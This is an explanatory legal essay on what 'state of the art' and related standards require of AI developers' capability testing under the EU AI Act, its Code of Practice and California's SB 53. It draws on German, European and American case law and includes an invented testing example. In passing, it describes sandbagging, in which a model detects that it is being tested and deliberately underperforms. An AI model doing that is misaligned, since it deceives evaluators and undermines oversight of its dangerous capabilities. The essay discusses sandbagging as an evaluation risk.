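# What "state of the art" and "best efforts" mean in law, and what they require of AI capability testing

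## Capability testing and the words the AI laws use

Lawyers often describe the care someone owes with an open-ended phrase instead of a list of steps. A producer has to keep up with the "state of the art", a contractor promises "best efforts", and a British employer must take every precaution that is "reasonably practicable". Courts and regulators then decide case by case what the phrase required. The first laws on advanced AI take the same approach. They require developers to examine what their models can do, out of concern that a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, but they seldom state how hard a developer must try to bring out those abilities. This omission matters because test results depend a good deal on the testers' effort and skill.

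### What a capability test measures

A capability test gives an AI model a set of tasks and counts how many it solves. In a hacking test, for example, the model might have to break into practice networks. Testers first have to write the model's instructions, decide how long it may reason, and build a scaffold (often called a harness), which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Developers train the public version of a model to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines a hacking task scores zero on that task even if it could have solved it.

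Elicitation is the technical work of getting all this right, so that the test measures the model's ability and not the tester's lack of effort. Under-elicitation is testing that understates the model's ability. Errors are mostly in this direction, because a clumsy test can easily make a model fail tasks it could have solved, but a model can't solve tasks that are beyond it unless the answers have leaked. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence of ability, while a low score may be due to either the model or the test.

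The effect can be surprisingly large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of harmless puzzle games without instructions, which the ARC Prize foundation uses to compare AI models with people. In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on two harnesses, and both results came out on the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable.

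OpenAI had already found out why this makes such a difference. In July 2026 its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game record once it grew past 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. With both settings changed, its score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

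Two details matter for any law that refers to effort. First, the better result cost less. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, and its 62.7% run cost $26,098. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", the Provider Adapter harness gave 96.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. Second, OpenAI investigated because it wanted a high score and had other evidence that the low one was wrong. A developer that tests for hacking ability has the opposite incentive, because a low score lets it release the model, and its staff may see no reason to question that score.

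The 62.7% figure is still accurate. ARC Prize publishes both results because one shows how models compare under identical conditions and the other shows how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. The two are easy to confuse, and TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. Safety raises a third question, which is what a criminal, or an ordinary customer with ordinary software, could get out of the model. A legal duty to test needs to specify which of the three the test should measure.

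### The wording of the European rules

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate those models in accordance with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. The category is meant to cover the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work.

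This sentence is awkward. "State of the art" describes the protocols and tools, so a provider could take an excellent protocol and run it half-heartedly. Paragraph 1(a) doesn't mention elicitation, so it doesn't support the argument that a good protocol would also fix the level of effort. It is also hard for a protocol to be both standardised and state of the art, because people need time to agree on a standard, and by then the best testers have usually moved on. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) called the Act relatively vague on how providers should carry out these duties, which seems fair.

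Most of the detail comes from the *Safety & Security Chapter* (here, "the Code") of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, and complying with one brings a "presumption of conformity". Article 55(2) gives that presumption only to harmonised standards, although CSET wrote that the Code carries it too. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission asks providers that have not signed the Code to report how they intend to comply. CSET is probably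 right that even these providers can use the Code to judge how much rigour the regulator will expect.

Four terms in the glossary of the European Commission's Code carry most of the meaning:

- "Model elicitation" is "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities" and its other traits, so that a test can accurately measure the full range "that can likely be attained".
- "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best ones for assessing and mitigating systemic risks at a given time.
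- "State of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
- "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary" for the purpose, whether a provider gets there by best practice, by the state of the art or by something more innovative still.

The state of the art is therefore a higher standard than best practice, which is what the industry accepts. A provider that tests exactly as well as its competitors agree it should has reached best practice, but that is not enough where the Code asks for "at least state-of-the-art" work. The glossary does not specify how far beyond best practice the state of the art lies, or who decides.

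Appendix 3.2 applies the higher standard to elicitation. Signatories must run their evaluations with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. One form of deception is sandbagging, where a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does worse. Examples of the techniques include more computing time per answer, better scaffolds and tools, prompt engineering, and fine-tuning (a short round of further training).

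The appendix sets two minimum requirements under this open phrase. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in the risk scenario. They must also match the model's expected use, with equivalent scaffolds and tools, including those in products that the provider plans and those already common for similar models. OpenAI says it uses the settings from the puzzle games, retained reasoning and condensed history, in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. A hacking test of the same model without those settings would fail the second requirement because it would fall short of ordinary use, and it would fall further short of skilled misuse.

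The requirement about misuse actors is harder to interpret because it depends on how capable an attacker the provider imagines. Elsewhere in the glossary, the European Commission describes one outside attacker as having roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, several months, and a budget of up to EUR 1 million. That definition applies to the rules on protecting the model from theft, not the rules on elicitation, but it is the closest the Code comes to quantifying what "skilled" might mean.

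Other provisions relax or tighten the duty. Recital 1 lets a provider use a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk, though a low score by itself will rarely be conclusive, for the reason given above. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin between the risk a provider measures and the risk it accepts. The margin must account for under-elicitation, among other uncertainties, so the drafters evidently assumed that even good tests miss something. Appendix 3.4 sets more specific requirements for resources. Evaluation teams must get access, as appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. They must also get enough time, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most cases. The Code uses the phrase "best efforts" for a different task in Measure 3.5, under which signatories monitor models after release for information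 that helps them forecast when a more dangerous model will arrive.

### The wording of the Californian rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Their main duty, set out in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which describes how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it assesses models against those thresholds, and its use of outside evaluators.

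Section 22757.12 doesn't use the terms "state of the art" or "best efforts", and it doesn't prescribe elicitation. The closest it comes to an outside benchmark is a duty to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This only requires the developer to describe an approach, and in European terms, industry consensus is a lower standard than the forefront of the field. A framework that promised only a quick automated test would be poor, but it's hard to find wording in the section that it would violate.

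A company that has written that it tests in a certain way must do so or face a civil penalty. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments and their results in a transparency report. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless a statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Because each developer is bound by what it has written, the level of effort required can differ between companies, and a cautious lawyer might advise promising less.

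The full text of SB 53 does contain some language of care, but in less useful places. In its opening findings, California (2025) declares that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This finding gives the legislature's reasons, and the act attaches no penalty to it. The act also requires a state consortium to make "reasonable efforts" to place a public computing cluster within the University of California.

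The laws also cover different kinds of hacking, which affects what a test should try to elicit. In the Code, cyber offence includes helping malicious people to attack. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight" and the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A test in which the model only advises a human hacker would be useful to the European regulator but only indirectly relevant to the Californian definition.

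### Conduct, result, and who is complaining

Lawyers in the French tradition distinguish obligations of conduct from obligations of result. A doctor has an obligation of conduct to treat a patient carefully, and may have met it even if the patient dies. A carrier has an obligation of result to deliver a parcel. If the parcel disappears, the carrier has breached that obligation however careful its drivers were, and can avoid liability only through narrow excuses such as a natural disaster.

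The European testing duties are obligations of conduct. Signatories must ensure a level of technique, and no provision obliges them to find every ability that a model has, even though "ensure", the verb in Appendix 3.2, sounds like the carrier's promise. A provider therefore breaks the duty by testing sloppily, even if the model turns out to be harmless, but not by missing a dangerous capability after testing properly. A regulator can't prove a breach from the outcome alone. It has to reconstruct what a good tester would have done, which is presumably why the European Commission's Code tells signatories to keep their reasons for choosing a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method.

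Some duties combine obligations of conduct and result. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that foreseeably produce intimate images of people without their consent and lack adequate safeguards. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, so good technique alone would not be enough. In California, the kind of obligation depends on how the company drafted its framework. A promise to spend four weeks on testing is one of conduct, while a promise that the testing will match that of skilled attackers comes closer to one of result, because one can check afterwards whether it did.

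The legal requirements also depend on who brings the case. A regulator enforces a duty owed to the public and can act before anyone is harmed. A victim seeking compensation sues under general liability law and has to show harm, a link between the harm and what the developer did, and usually some fault or defect. Breaking a testing rule doesn't by itself make a developer liable to a victim, and following the rule doesn't necessarily protect it. California's SB 53 makes this separation explicit. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, but the act doesn't limit rights or remedies under existing law. A later California statute, SB 813 of September 2026, creates a state credential for AI auditors. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit under that statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, a phrase whose exact meaning is unclear, according to Mondaq's *California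 Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Older case law should be read with the same care. A court that decides whether a producer must compensate an injured customer, or whether a business partner tried hard enough under a contract, is settling a private claim. Its judgment can show how judges read a phrase such as "state of the art", but a regulator enforcing Article 55 is not bound to read it the same way.

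### The example test

An invented case, called the example test from here on, makes the standards easier to compare. All its facts and figures are fictional.

In March 2026 a large developer, subject to both the AI Act and SB 53, tests a new model for cyber offence. Under its published framework, a model that solves 50% of the tasks counts as dangerous. In the framework, the developer also promises testing that matches skilled attackers. It spends $200,000 over ten working days and tests the version it trained to refuse dangerous requests. The model solves 30% of the tasks, and the developer releases it before June. The developer left out three steps, A, B and C. The table shows what the model would have scored in the March test if the developer had added each step on its own.

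| Step | What it is | Who knew of it in March 2026 | Extra cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A better scaffold | Anyone who followed the field; it came out in July 2025 | $50,000 | 42% |
| B | Testing a version without refusal training | Two of the developer's five rivals did it; the public knew only an outline | $400,000 | 55% |
| C | A new elicitation method | Nobody had published it; it first appeared in June 2026 | None given | 70% |

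Step A seems to be the clearest omission. The scaffold had been public for eight months and would have increased the budget by a quarter. Yet 42% is still below the threshold, so the developer could argue that the omission did not affect its decision. An opponent could reply that 42% leaves much less room for a safety margin than 30%.

Step B would have put the model over the threshold. But it would have cost twice as much as the whole test did, and most rivals did not use it, so a standard based on common practice may excuse the developer where one based on the forefront of the field would not. The developer's position would be weaker if it had signed the Code, because Appendix 3.4 provides for access, "as appropriate", to the version with the fewest safety mitigations and gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time. Both provisions leave some flexibility.

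With step C, the model scores more than double the reported 30%. The developer could not have bought the method in March, because nobody had published it, though a determined research team might conceivably have discovered it. Whether the developer is responsible for the underestimate depends on the date the law uses to judge its knowledge, and on whether anyone expected it to do its own research.

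## Whose practice sets the state of the art: the industry's or the scientific forefront's

The developer in the example test skipped a scaffold that had been public for eight months (step A) and a method that two of its five rivals used (step B). Whether it fell short of the "state of the art" depends on whose work that phrase refers to. Lawyers have used it in at least three ways. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose restatements of the law US courts often follow, listed them in 1998: industry custom, which is what firms usually do; the safest and most advanced technology in commercial use; and the cutting edge of scientific knowledge. The institute called this confusion unfortunate, and the European AI rules have added to it.

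### The three levels in the Kalkar decision

German law has a separate name for each level, and the usual authority for them is a case about a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the authorities gave a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar its first construction permit, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the operator had to take every precaution that was necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A lower court thought this too vague for such a dangerous plant and wanted parliament to set more concrete criteria. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the act, and in doing so the judges described three ways for a law to keep up with technical progress:

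- "Generally recognised rules of technology" (*allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik*). An agency or court only has to find out what most practising technicians think. This is fairly easy, but the answer lags behind new developments.
- "State of technology" (*Stand der Technik*). A method can count before it has general recognition or a record in practice. Courts and agencies then find the facts harder to establish, because they can't simply ask what the majority thinks.
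- "State of science and technology" (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*), the level in the Atomic Energy Act. Precautions have to follow current scientific knowledge.

The third level is strict. According to the German text of the judgment, the authorities must refuse the licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary but engineers can't build it yet.

The judges accepted the open wording because they thought rigid rules would hold back both technical development and safety. They also made the duty stricter as the possible harm gets worse, by lowering the acceptable probability of an accident. But they admitted that open terms leave the hard task of deciding what they require to the agencies and, if someone sues, to the courts, rather than to parliament. Under the AI Act, that task falls first to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most advanced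 models.

The German levels only partly match the terms in the Code:

| German level | What decides it | Nearest term in the Code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules | The majority view of practising technicians | Best practice | The Code looks only to providers, and to what they accept as best |
| State of technology | Advanced methods, with or without general recognition | State of the art | The Code's term also covers research and governance |
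| State of science and technology | Current scientific knowledge, feasible or not | State of the art, read strictly | The Code asks for techniques, which a tester must be able to use |
| No equivalent | | "More innovative" methods | A provider may choose them but doesn't owe them |

"State of the art" refers to different levels in different texts. English translations of *Kalkar* use it for *Stand der Technik*, the middle of three levels. The Code uses it for the forefront of research, the highest level that a provider can owe. The German version of Article 55 of the AI Act also has *Stand der Technik*, which a German engineer would naturally place in the middle. EU courts give such terms a meaning of their own and compare all the language versions, so German usage doesn't settle the question, but two careful readers could easily disagree about what a provider must do.

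The top level also differs: it is the strictest duty in *Kalkar* but an option in the European Commission's Code. Under recital (f) of the Code, a provider that achieves equal or better safety by more efficient means has advanced the state of the art, and its method merits "consideration for wider adoption". A method that one firm develops voluntarily may therefore later become a duty for its competitors.

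It's hard to tell how far the Code goes beyond what firms already do. CSET judged that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". But *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies for most of the measures it examined. Both could be right, because a passage in a policy document shows that a company has considered a measure but is weak evidence of how thoroughly the company carries it out. The Code's elicitation rules are mostly about thoroughness.

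### A lower reading from medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also uses a milder version of the phrase, requiring manufacturers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The word "acknowledged" makes this standard similar to the first German level. An international forum of device regulators explains the term as what people currently and generally accept as good practice in technology and medicine, which need not be the most advanced solution. This makes sense for a heart valve, because a proven design may well be safer than a new one.

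The Commission took a similar position in its draft request for technical standards on AI. According to *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), the draft did not equate the state of the art with research "still in an experimental stage or with insufficient technological maturity". The article criticises this definition as vague to the point of being circular, because it leaves unclear whether standards have to match the current state of technology or whether the state of the art is whatever the standards contain.

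A provider that has signed the Code can't rely much on this lower reading, because its glossary refers to the forefront and "beyond best practice". A provider outside the Code has a better argument, since the Act doesn't define "state of the art". But the medical reasoning applies poorly to testing, because an unproven elicitation method doesn't put a patient at risk the way an unproven implant does, and if the method fails, testers can still report the score from the older one.

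### Custom against feasibility in American courts

Decades earlier, American judges had to decide whether common practice could excuse a whole industry. In March 1928 a storm off the Atlantic coast sank two coal barges under tow. Radio stations had broadcast weather warnings, but the tugs, including the *T.J. Hooper*, had no working receivers. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) recounts that some tugboat crews carried radios at the time and others did not. The owners argued that custom didn't require radios, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held them liable. He wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

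Lawyers often quote this passage, and it's easy to read too much into it. Hand didn't expect tug owners to invent anything. The radios were "available", and he noted that an adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable. Some tugs had radios, so there was no settled custom against them, and Hand's strongest statements were therefore broader than the case required.

*Boatland of Houston v. Bailey*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in 1980, concerned a device that was harder to get. In 1973 Samuel Bailey's fishing boat hit a submerged tree stump and threw him into the water. The motor kept running, the boat circled, and the propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat was defective because it lacked a kill switch, which stops the motor when the driver falls out and might have saved him. But the boat dated from 1971. The inventor of one such switch testified that he did not start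 work on it until November 1972, and the seller's witnesses testified that no kill switches were on the market when the boat was sold.

The jury sided with the seller, and the court let the verdict stand. The court distinguished custom from the state of the art, which it described as the technological environment when the product was made, including scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and the practicalities of putting a design into use. The lack of kill switches on the market therefore mattered much more as evidence of what a boatbuilder could have done than as evidence of what boatbuilders usually did.

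The dissenting judge, Robert Campbell, wrote scornfully that a kill switch was one of the simplest mechanical devices imaginable, and that a manufacturer could have made its own without waiting for someone else to invent one. The majority gave weight to whether a buyer could get the device, while Campbell considered whether a competent manufacturer could build it. His approach seems to fit AI developers better, because they build much of their testing equipment themselves. A company that can train one of the world's most capable models will struggle to argue that it couldn't have built a scaffold just because none was for sale.

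The American Law Institute made feasibility a formal test in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under section 2(b), a product has a defective design if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced its foreseeable risks and the omission of that design makes the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant has to prove both. Industry custom is relevant evidence, because it's hard to show that a safer design was practical if the defendant's product was already the safest on sale. But custom isn't decisive, and according to the institute's commentary, a claimant can win with convincing expert testimony even if no manufacturer had adopted the alternative or considered selling it.

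For capability testing, the equivalent would be a reasonable alternative test. The comparison is limited because section 2(b) judges products, not the tests behind them. Someone harmed by a model would have to identify a safer design for it, such as a stronger safeguard, and a test the developer skipped would only help explain why it hadn't built that design. California, where SB 53 applies, doesn't follow section 2(b). Once a claimant there shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

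Written technical standards carry little more authority in these cases than custom does. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported court decisions on technology and concluded that compliance with a standard "is almost never conclusive", while noncompliance is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. In a case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, for example, the judge allowed the company to cite an engineering standard on levels of driving automation. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million, although only the jurors know how they weighed the standard.

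Doctors are the main exception, because professional custom largely defines the care they owe. Hurwitz and Lu connect this with medicine's status as a licensed profession that disciplines its own members. Computer scientists have no such system. AI standards also lack the long record of accidents that makes older standards informative, so Hurwitz and Lu predict that courts will treat AI standards as evidence but seldom accept compliance with them as a defense.

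This finding needs some care because the survey is small, by the article's own account, and Hurwitz and Lu disclose that they used ChatGPT for both research and drafting. At least one phrase they attribute to *The T.J. Hooper*, "collective and cumulative learning", doesn't seem to come from Hand's opinion. The main conclusion is probably right, because it agrees with decades of American case law and treatises. But it concerns compensation for victims, and the presumption of conformity would oblige a European regulator to give a harmonised standard more weight.

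### A proposal to let experts decide

Under both lines of precedent, someone has to find out what the best methods are. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for this in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. The memo, published on 29 April, came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a think tank. One of its 17 authors, Marta Ziosi, had been vice-chair of a working group for the Code, but the memo has no official standing.

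In the glossary, best practice is what providers accept and the state of the art goes beyond it, so providers' acceptance can't define the state of the art. Eder and colleagues conclude that scientific debate among a wider group, including scholars, civil society and independent experts, has to establish it. Anyone, including a provider, can still push the forefront forward if the evidence holds up. The Future Society (2026), which summarised the memo under the same title, gives peer review, independent reproduction and structured questioning of experts as ways to check the evidence. The need for a wider debate is open to doubt, because the glossary would also allow a regulator to decide alone. But Eder and colleagues' reading is sensible, and it deals with the difficulty that the *Kalkar* judges saw in the middle level, where an agency can't rely on a majority of practitioners.

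A method would have to meet three criteria:

- *Availability.* Providers must be able to adopt the method in practice, so an aspiration doesn't count. The method need not be fully public. Where publication would create a security risk or make the method less effective, partial disclosure can be enough.
- *Proportionality.* The method should offer the best trade-off between effectiveness and burden. Where the risk is high or uncertain, the precautionary principle justifies a more demanding method even at greater cost.
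- *Verifiability.* Outsiders must be able to check the claim, which requires transparent documentation and, for empirical tests, reproducible results.

Eder and colleagues base these criteria on precedent in EU law. Proportionality is the easiest to trace, since it is a general principle of EU law, and recitals (c) and (g) of the European Commission's Code refer to both proportionality and precaution. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) connects the principle with the Code's staged approach, in which the results of lighter tests determine whether more extensive ones should follow. British safety law is more detailed on the separate question of how much cost can excuse.

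The closest parallel for availability is probably the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, which requires factories to use the "best available techniques". A technique counts as available if firms in the sector can reasonably get access to it and could use it under economically and technically viable conditions, even if it isn't common. The Commission organises an exchange of information between governments, industry and environmental groups, and publishes the results in reference documents for each sector. An expert process like this can give an open phrase definite content, but it can also be slow, since the Commission aims to update each document at least every eight years.

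The procedure for AI would have to be much faster. In the memo's first stage, experts monitor risk management for gaps. In the second, anyone can develop a method to fill a gap and share the evidence with the AI Office. The AI Office then assesses the method and announces any change in what counts as state of the art. Where necessary, the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office, helps with the assessment.

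The Future Society also recommends that the AI Office keep a public register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. A taskforce of signatories currently passes this information to providers, and a register would also make it available to researchers and auditors. The other recommendations are guidance on how to measure effectiveness, secure channels for submitting evidence, a formal role for the Scientific Panel in disputes, and regular consultation of existing expert networks such as the national AI safety institutes.

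A register would give developers fair warning, and a dated entry would settle many arguments about what they should have known. But companies might treat the list as complete and do nothing that wasn't on it. If the AI Office was slow to add new methods, the state of the art would fall to the first German level, except that an official list would set it instead of the majority view. Experts may also be slow to agree. Two months before the memo, several of the same people had contributed to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and its title suggests that much remains unsettled.

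### When a few firms hold the knowledge

One objection is that the "broader expert ecosystem" may not know enough. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the Code's chapter assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. These companies have the computing power and the models, including unreleased versions, and they don't publish everything they learn about testing. An academic can invent a better scaffold, but will find it hard to show that it works on a model available only inside the company.

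The puzzle-game tests partly support the objection. OpenAI knew how its model normally handled its own reasoning, which let it work out why the model was scoring so badly. Outsiders were slower to discover the problem but fully able to check the solution, and the memo's procedure relies mainly on their ability to check.

The Code also gives outsiders more access than the objection assumes. Appendix 3.5 generally requires independent evaluators before release. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must also give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to released models, including each model's version with the fewest safety mitigations. This doesn't apply to a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment. More importantly, each signatory's Model Report to the AI Office must explain how the company elicited the model's abilities. The AI Office can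 compare methods across companies even when the companies can't see each other's.

The AI Office would find it harder to use that knowledge, because it has to protect confidential information. It might know that one company's method is far better and still be unable to tell the others how it works. Companies also have mixed reasons to volunteer evidence. A developer that submits an expensive new method may end up with a duty to keep using it. But a developer that already uses the method has a reason to submit it, since it loses little and can impose the same expense on its rivals. The proposal would probably work best for methods that some firms use and others avoid, and least well for a method that a single firm has discovered and would like to keep to itself.

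### Steps A and B by each benchmark

| Benchmark | Would it require step A? | Would it require step B? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry custom | Only if most rivals used the scaffold | No, three of five rivals did without it |
| Best practice in the Code | Probably | Depends on what rivals think of it |
| Generally acknowledged state of the art (medical devices) | Probably | Probably not |
| Feasible alternative (*T.J. Hooper*, *Boatland*, section 2(b)) | Yes | Probably |
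| State of the art in the Code | Yes | Very probably |
| State of science and technology (*Kalkar*) | Yes | Yes |
| Criteria in the Eder memo | Yes | Unclear |

Step A looks like the radio on the tugs, because the scaffold was public and fairly cheap, and any competent team could have used it. Custom is the only benchmark that might excuse the developer, since most firms may not have used the scaffold even though everyone knew of it. The second half of the section 2(b) test is a bigger obstacle for a claimant. Step A alone would not have taken the model over the threshold, so omitting it may not have made the release unreasonable.

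The benchmarks give different answers for step B. A count of firms favours the developer, because only two of the six companies compared had done it, but two more adopters would make a majority. Best practice in the Code also depends on which methods providers accept as best, and the three rivals that skipped step B may have agreed that it was the better test but found it too expensive. Feasibility counts against the developer, because two rivals had done step B. The developer didn't need their exact procedure, since it had added the refusal training itself and could have tested a version without it. Judge Campbell would have given little weight to the argument that only an outline of the procedure was public.

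The memo's criteria give the least certain answer. Step B was available to a developer with these resources. On proportionality, it would have added 25 points to the score for $400,000, compared with 12 points for $50,000 from step A, so step A bought nearly four times as much per dollar. But only step B would have shown that the model was over the threshold, and the precautionary principle supports paying more for that. The difficult criterion is verifiability, because if the two rivals had published no results that outsiders could reproduce, step B might not have qualified as state of the art, even though it was in regular use and worked. The developer would then escape a duty because its competitors had been secretive. If it had signed the Code, Appendix 3.4 would still apply. And if the rivals had described step B in their Model Reports, the AI Office would already know how well it worked.

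## What scientific knowledge a developer is taken to have

In the example test, two rivals used step B and the public knew only an outline of it. European courts have long had to decide how much of other people's knowledge a company must answer for, because of a defence in the 1985 product liability directive (Directive 85/374). Under the directive, a producer pays for damage caused by a defect in its product even if it was careful. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

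Under Article 7(e), which lawyers call the development risks defence, the producer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the product went on the market. Evidence that its own staff worked carefully won't be enough, because the defence depends on what anyone could have found out.

The defence was a political compromise. Talks on the directive began after the scandal over thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. The European Commission's first proposal made producers liable even for defects that nobody could have known about. Opponents replied that insuring against unknown risks would be expensive and would hold back innovation. A later study for the Commission concluded that this argument was well founded and that the defence also pushed firms to keep up with state-of-the-art knowledge.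 But the defence can only have that effect if courts apply it strictly, because a company that could plead its own ignorance would have little reason to read the literature.

### The most advanced knowledge, if it was accessible

The main authority is the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain had rewritten the defence in its Consumer Protection Act to refer to what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered. The Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability into ordinary negligence, because a producer could defend itself by pointing to the usual precautions in its industry.

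The Commission lost because it hadn't shown that British courts would apply the act more leniently than the directive, and the act itself required them to follow the directive. But the judges held that Article 7(e) concerns the objective state of knowledge, "including the most advanced level", and that the law presumes the producer to be informed of it. The producer's actual knowledge doesn't matter, nor do the practices and safety standards of its industry. The judges also found it implicit in the wording that the knowledge must have been "accessible" when the product went into circulation. They admitted that this requirement would be difficult to interpret and left it to national courts.

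Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court before it ruled, argued that a single scientific opinion can be enough to make a risk foreseeable, even if every other expert disagrees. This is far stricter than a test of what most practitioners accept, and it is close to the top level in *Kalkar*. The European judges never expressly approved all of Tesauro's opinion, but *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001), an English judgment on the same defence, quotes it at length and treats it as the law.

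Tesauro then used an example from the Commission to explain when knowledge is inaccessible. An American university researcher publishes a study in English in an international journal. An academic in Manchuria publishes similar research in Chinese, in a local journal that doesn't leave the region. Tesauro thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of the second study. The relevant knowledge covers everything in "the information circuit of the scientific community as a whole", but a court must consider whether the information had a realistic chance to circulate.

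The Manchuria example is dated, because a Chinese paper on AI is now likely to be online and a developer of language models could use them to translate it. Distance and language will therefore seldom excuse a developer for not knowing about research, but secrecy still might. The English judge, Michael Burton, found it unclear what the Manchuria exception meant in practice and suggested that a better example might be unpublished research kept inside a particular company's laboratory or research department. He didn't need to decide this, so the remark doesn't bind other courts, but it describes step B rather well.

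### Known risks that tests can't find

The 114 claimants in Burton's case had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products after 1 March 1988. Specialists had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried the infection, and in Britain they put the share at between 1% and 3%. But when most of the claimants fell ill, nobody could tell which bags were infected, because scientists either hadn't yet identified the virus or had no test for it. Britain began routine screening in September 1991.

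Both sides accepted that the general risk was known. They disagreed about what counted as the "defect" that knowledge had to reveal. The claimants argued that it was enough to know that blood could be infected. The blood authorities argued that knowledge had to make it possible to find the infection in the particular bag. The wording doesn't settle the matter, and each side pointed out that the drafters could have made the other's reading clearer by adding a few words.

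Burton sided with the claimants. According to legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, he based his decision on the purpose of the directive, which was to make compensation easier, with an exception for truly unknown risks. A producer that knows some of its goods are dangerous, but can't tell which ones, can insure itself or stop selling. If it continues, it bears the risk. The blood authorities couldn't stop, because they had a duty to supply hospitals, but Burton still held them liable.

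He accepted that products with a fault that appears in only some items "may qualify once" for the defence. The producer may rely on it the first time such a fault comes to light, but not afterwards, because the risk is then known.

He also considered what would follow if he was wrong. He found that the infection had become discoverable in individual donations from 1 March 1990, eighteen months before routine screening began (Queen's Bench Division, *A and others v National Blood Authority and another*, 2001). So even on the authorities' own reading, the defence would have failed for infections from that date.

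In two later cases about hip implants, *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), other English judges rejected part of his judgment, his view that a court deciding whether a product is defective must ignore whether the producer could have avoided the danger. Both claims failed because the implants weren't defective, so neither outcome depended on the development risks defence.

In the German case that Burton discussed, a bottle of mineral water exploded in June 1990 and severely injured a nine-year-old girl's eyes, according to BIICL's *Sparkling Water Bottle*, a summary by a British research institute. The bottle exploded because of a hairline crack, which the bottler had missed even though it used the latest technology and inspected its bottles in seven different ways.

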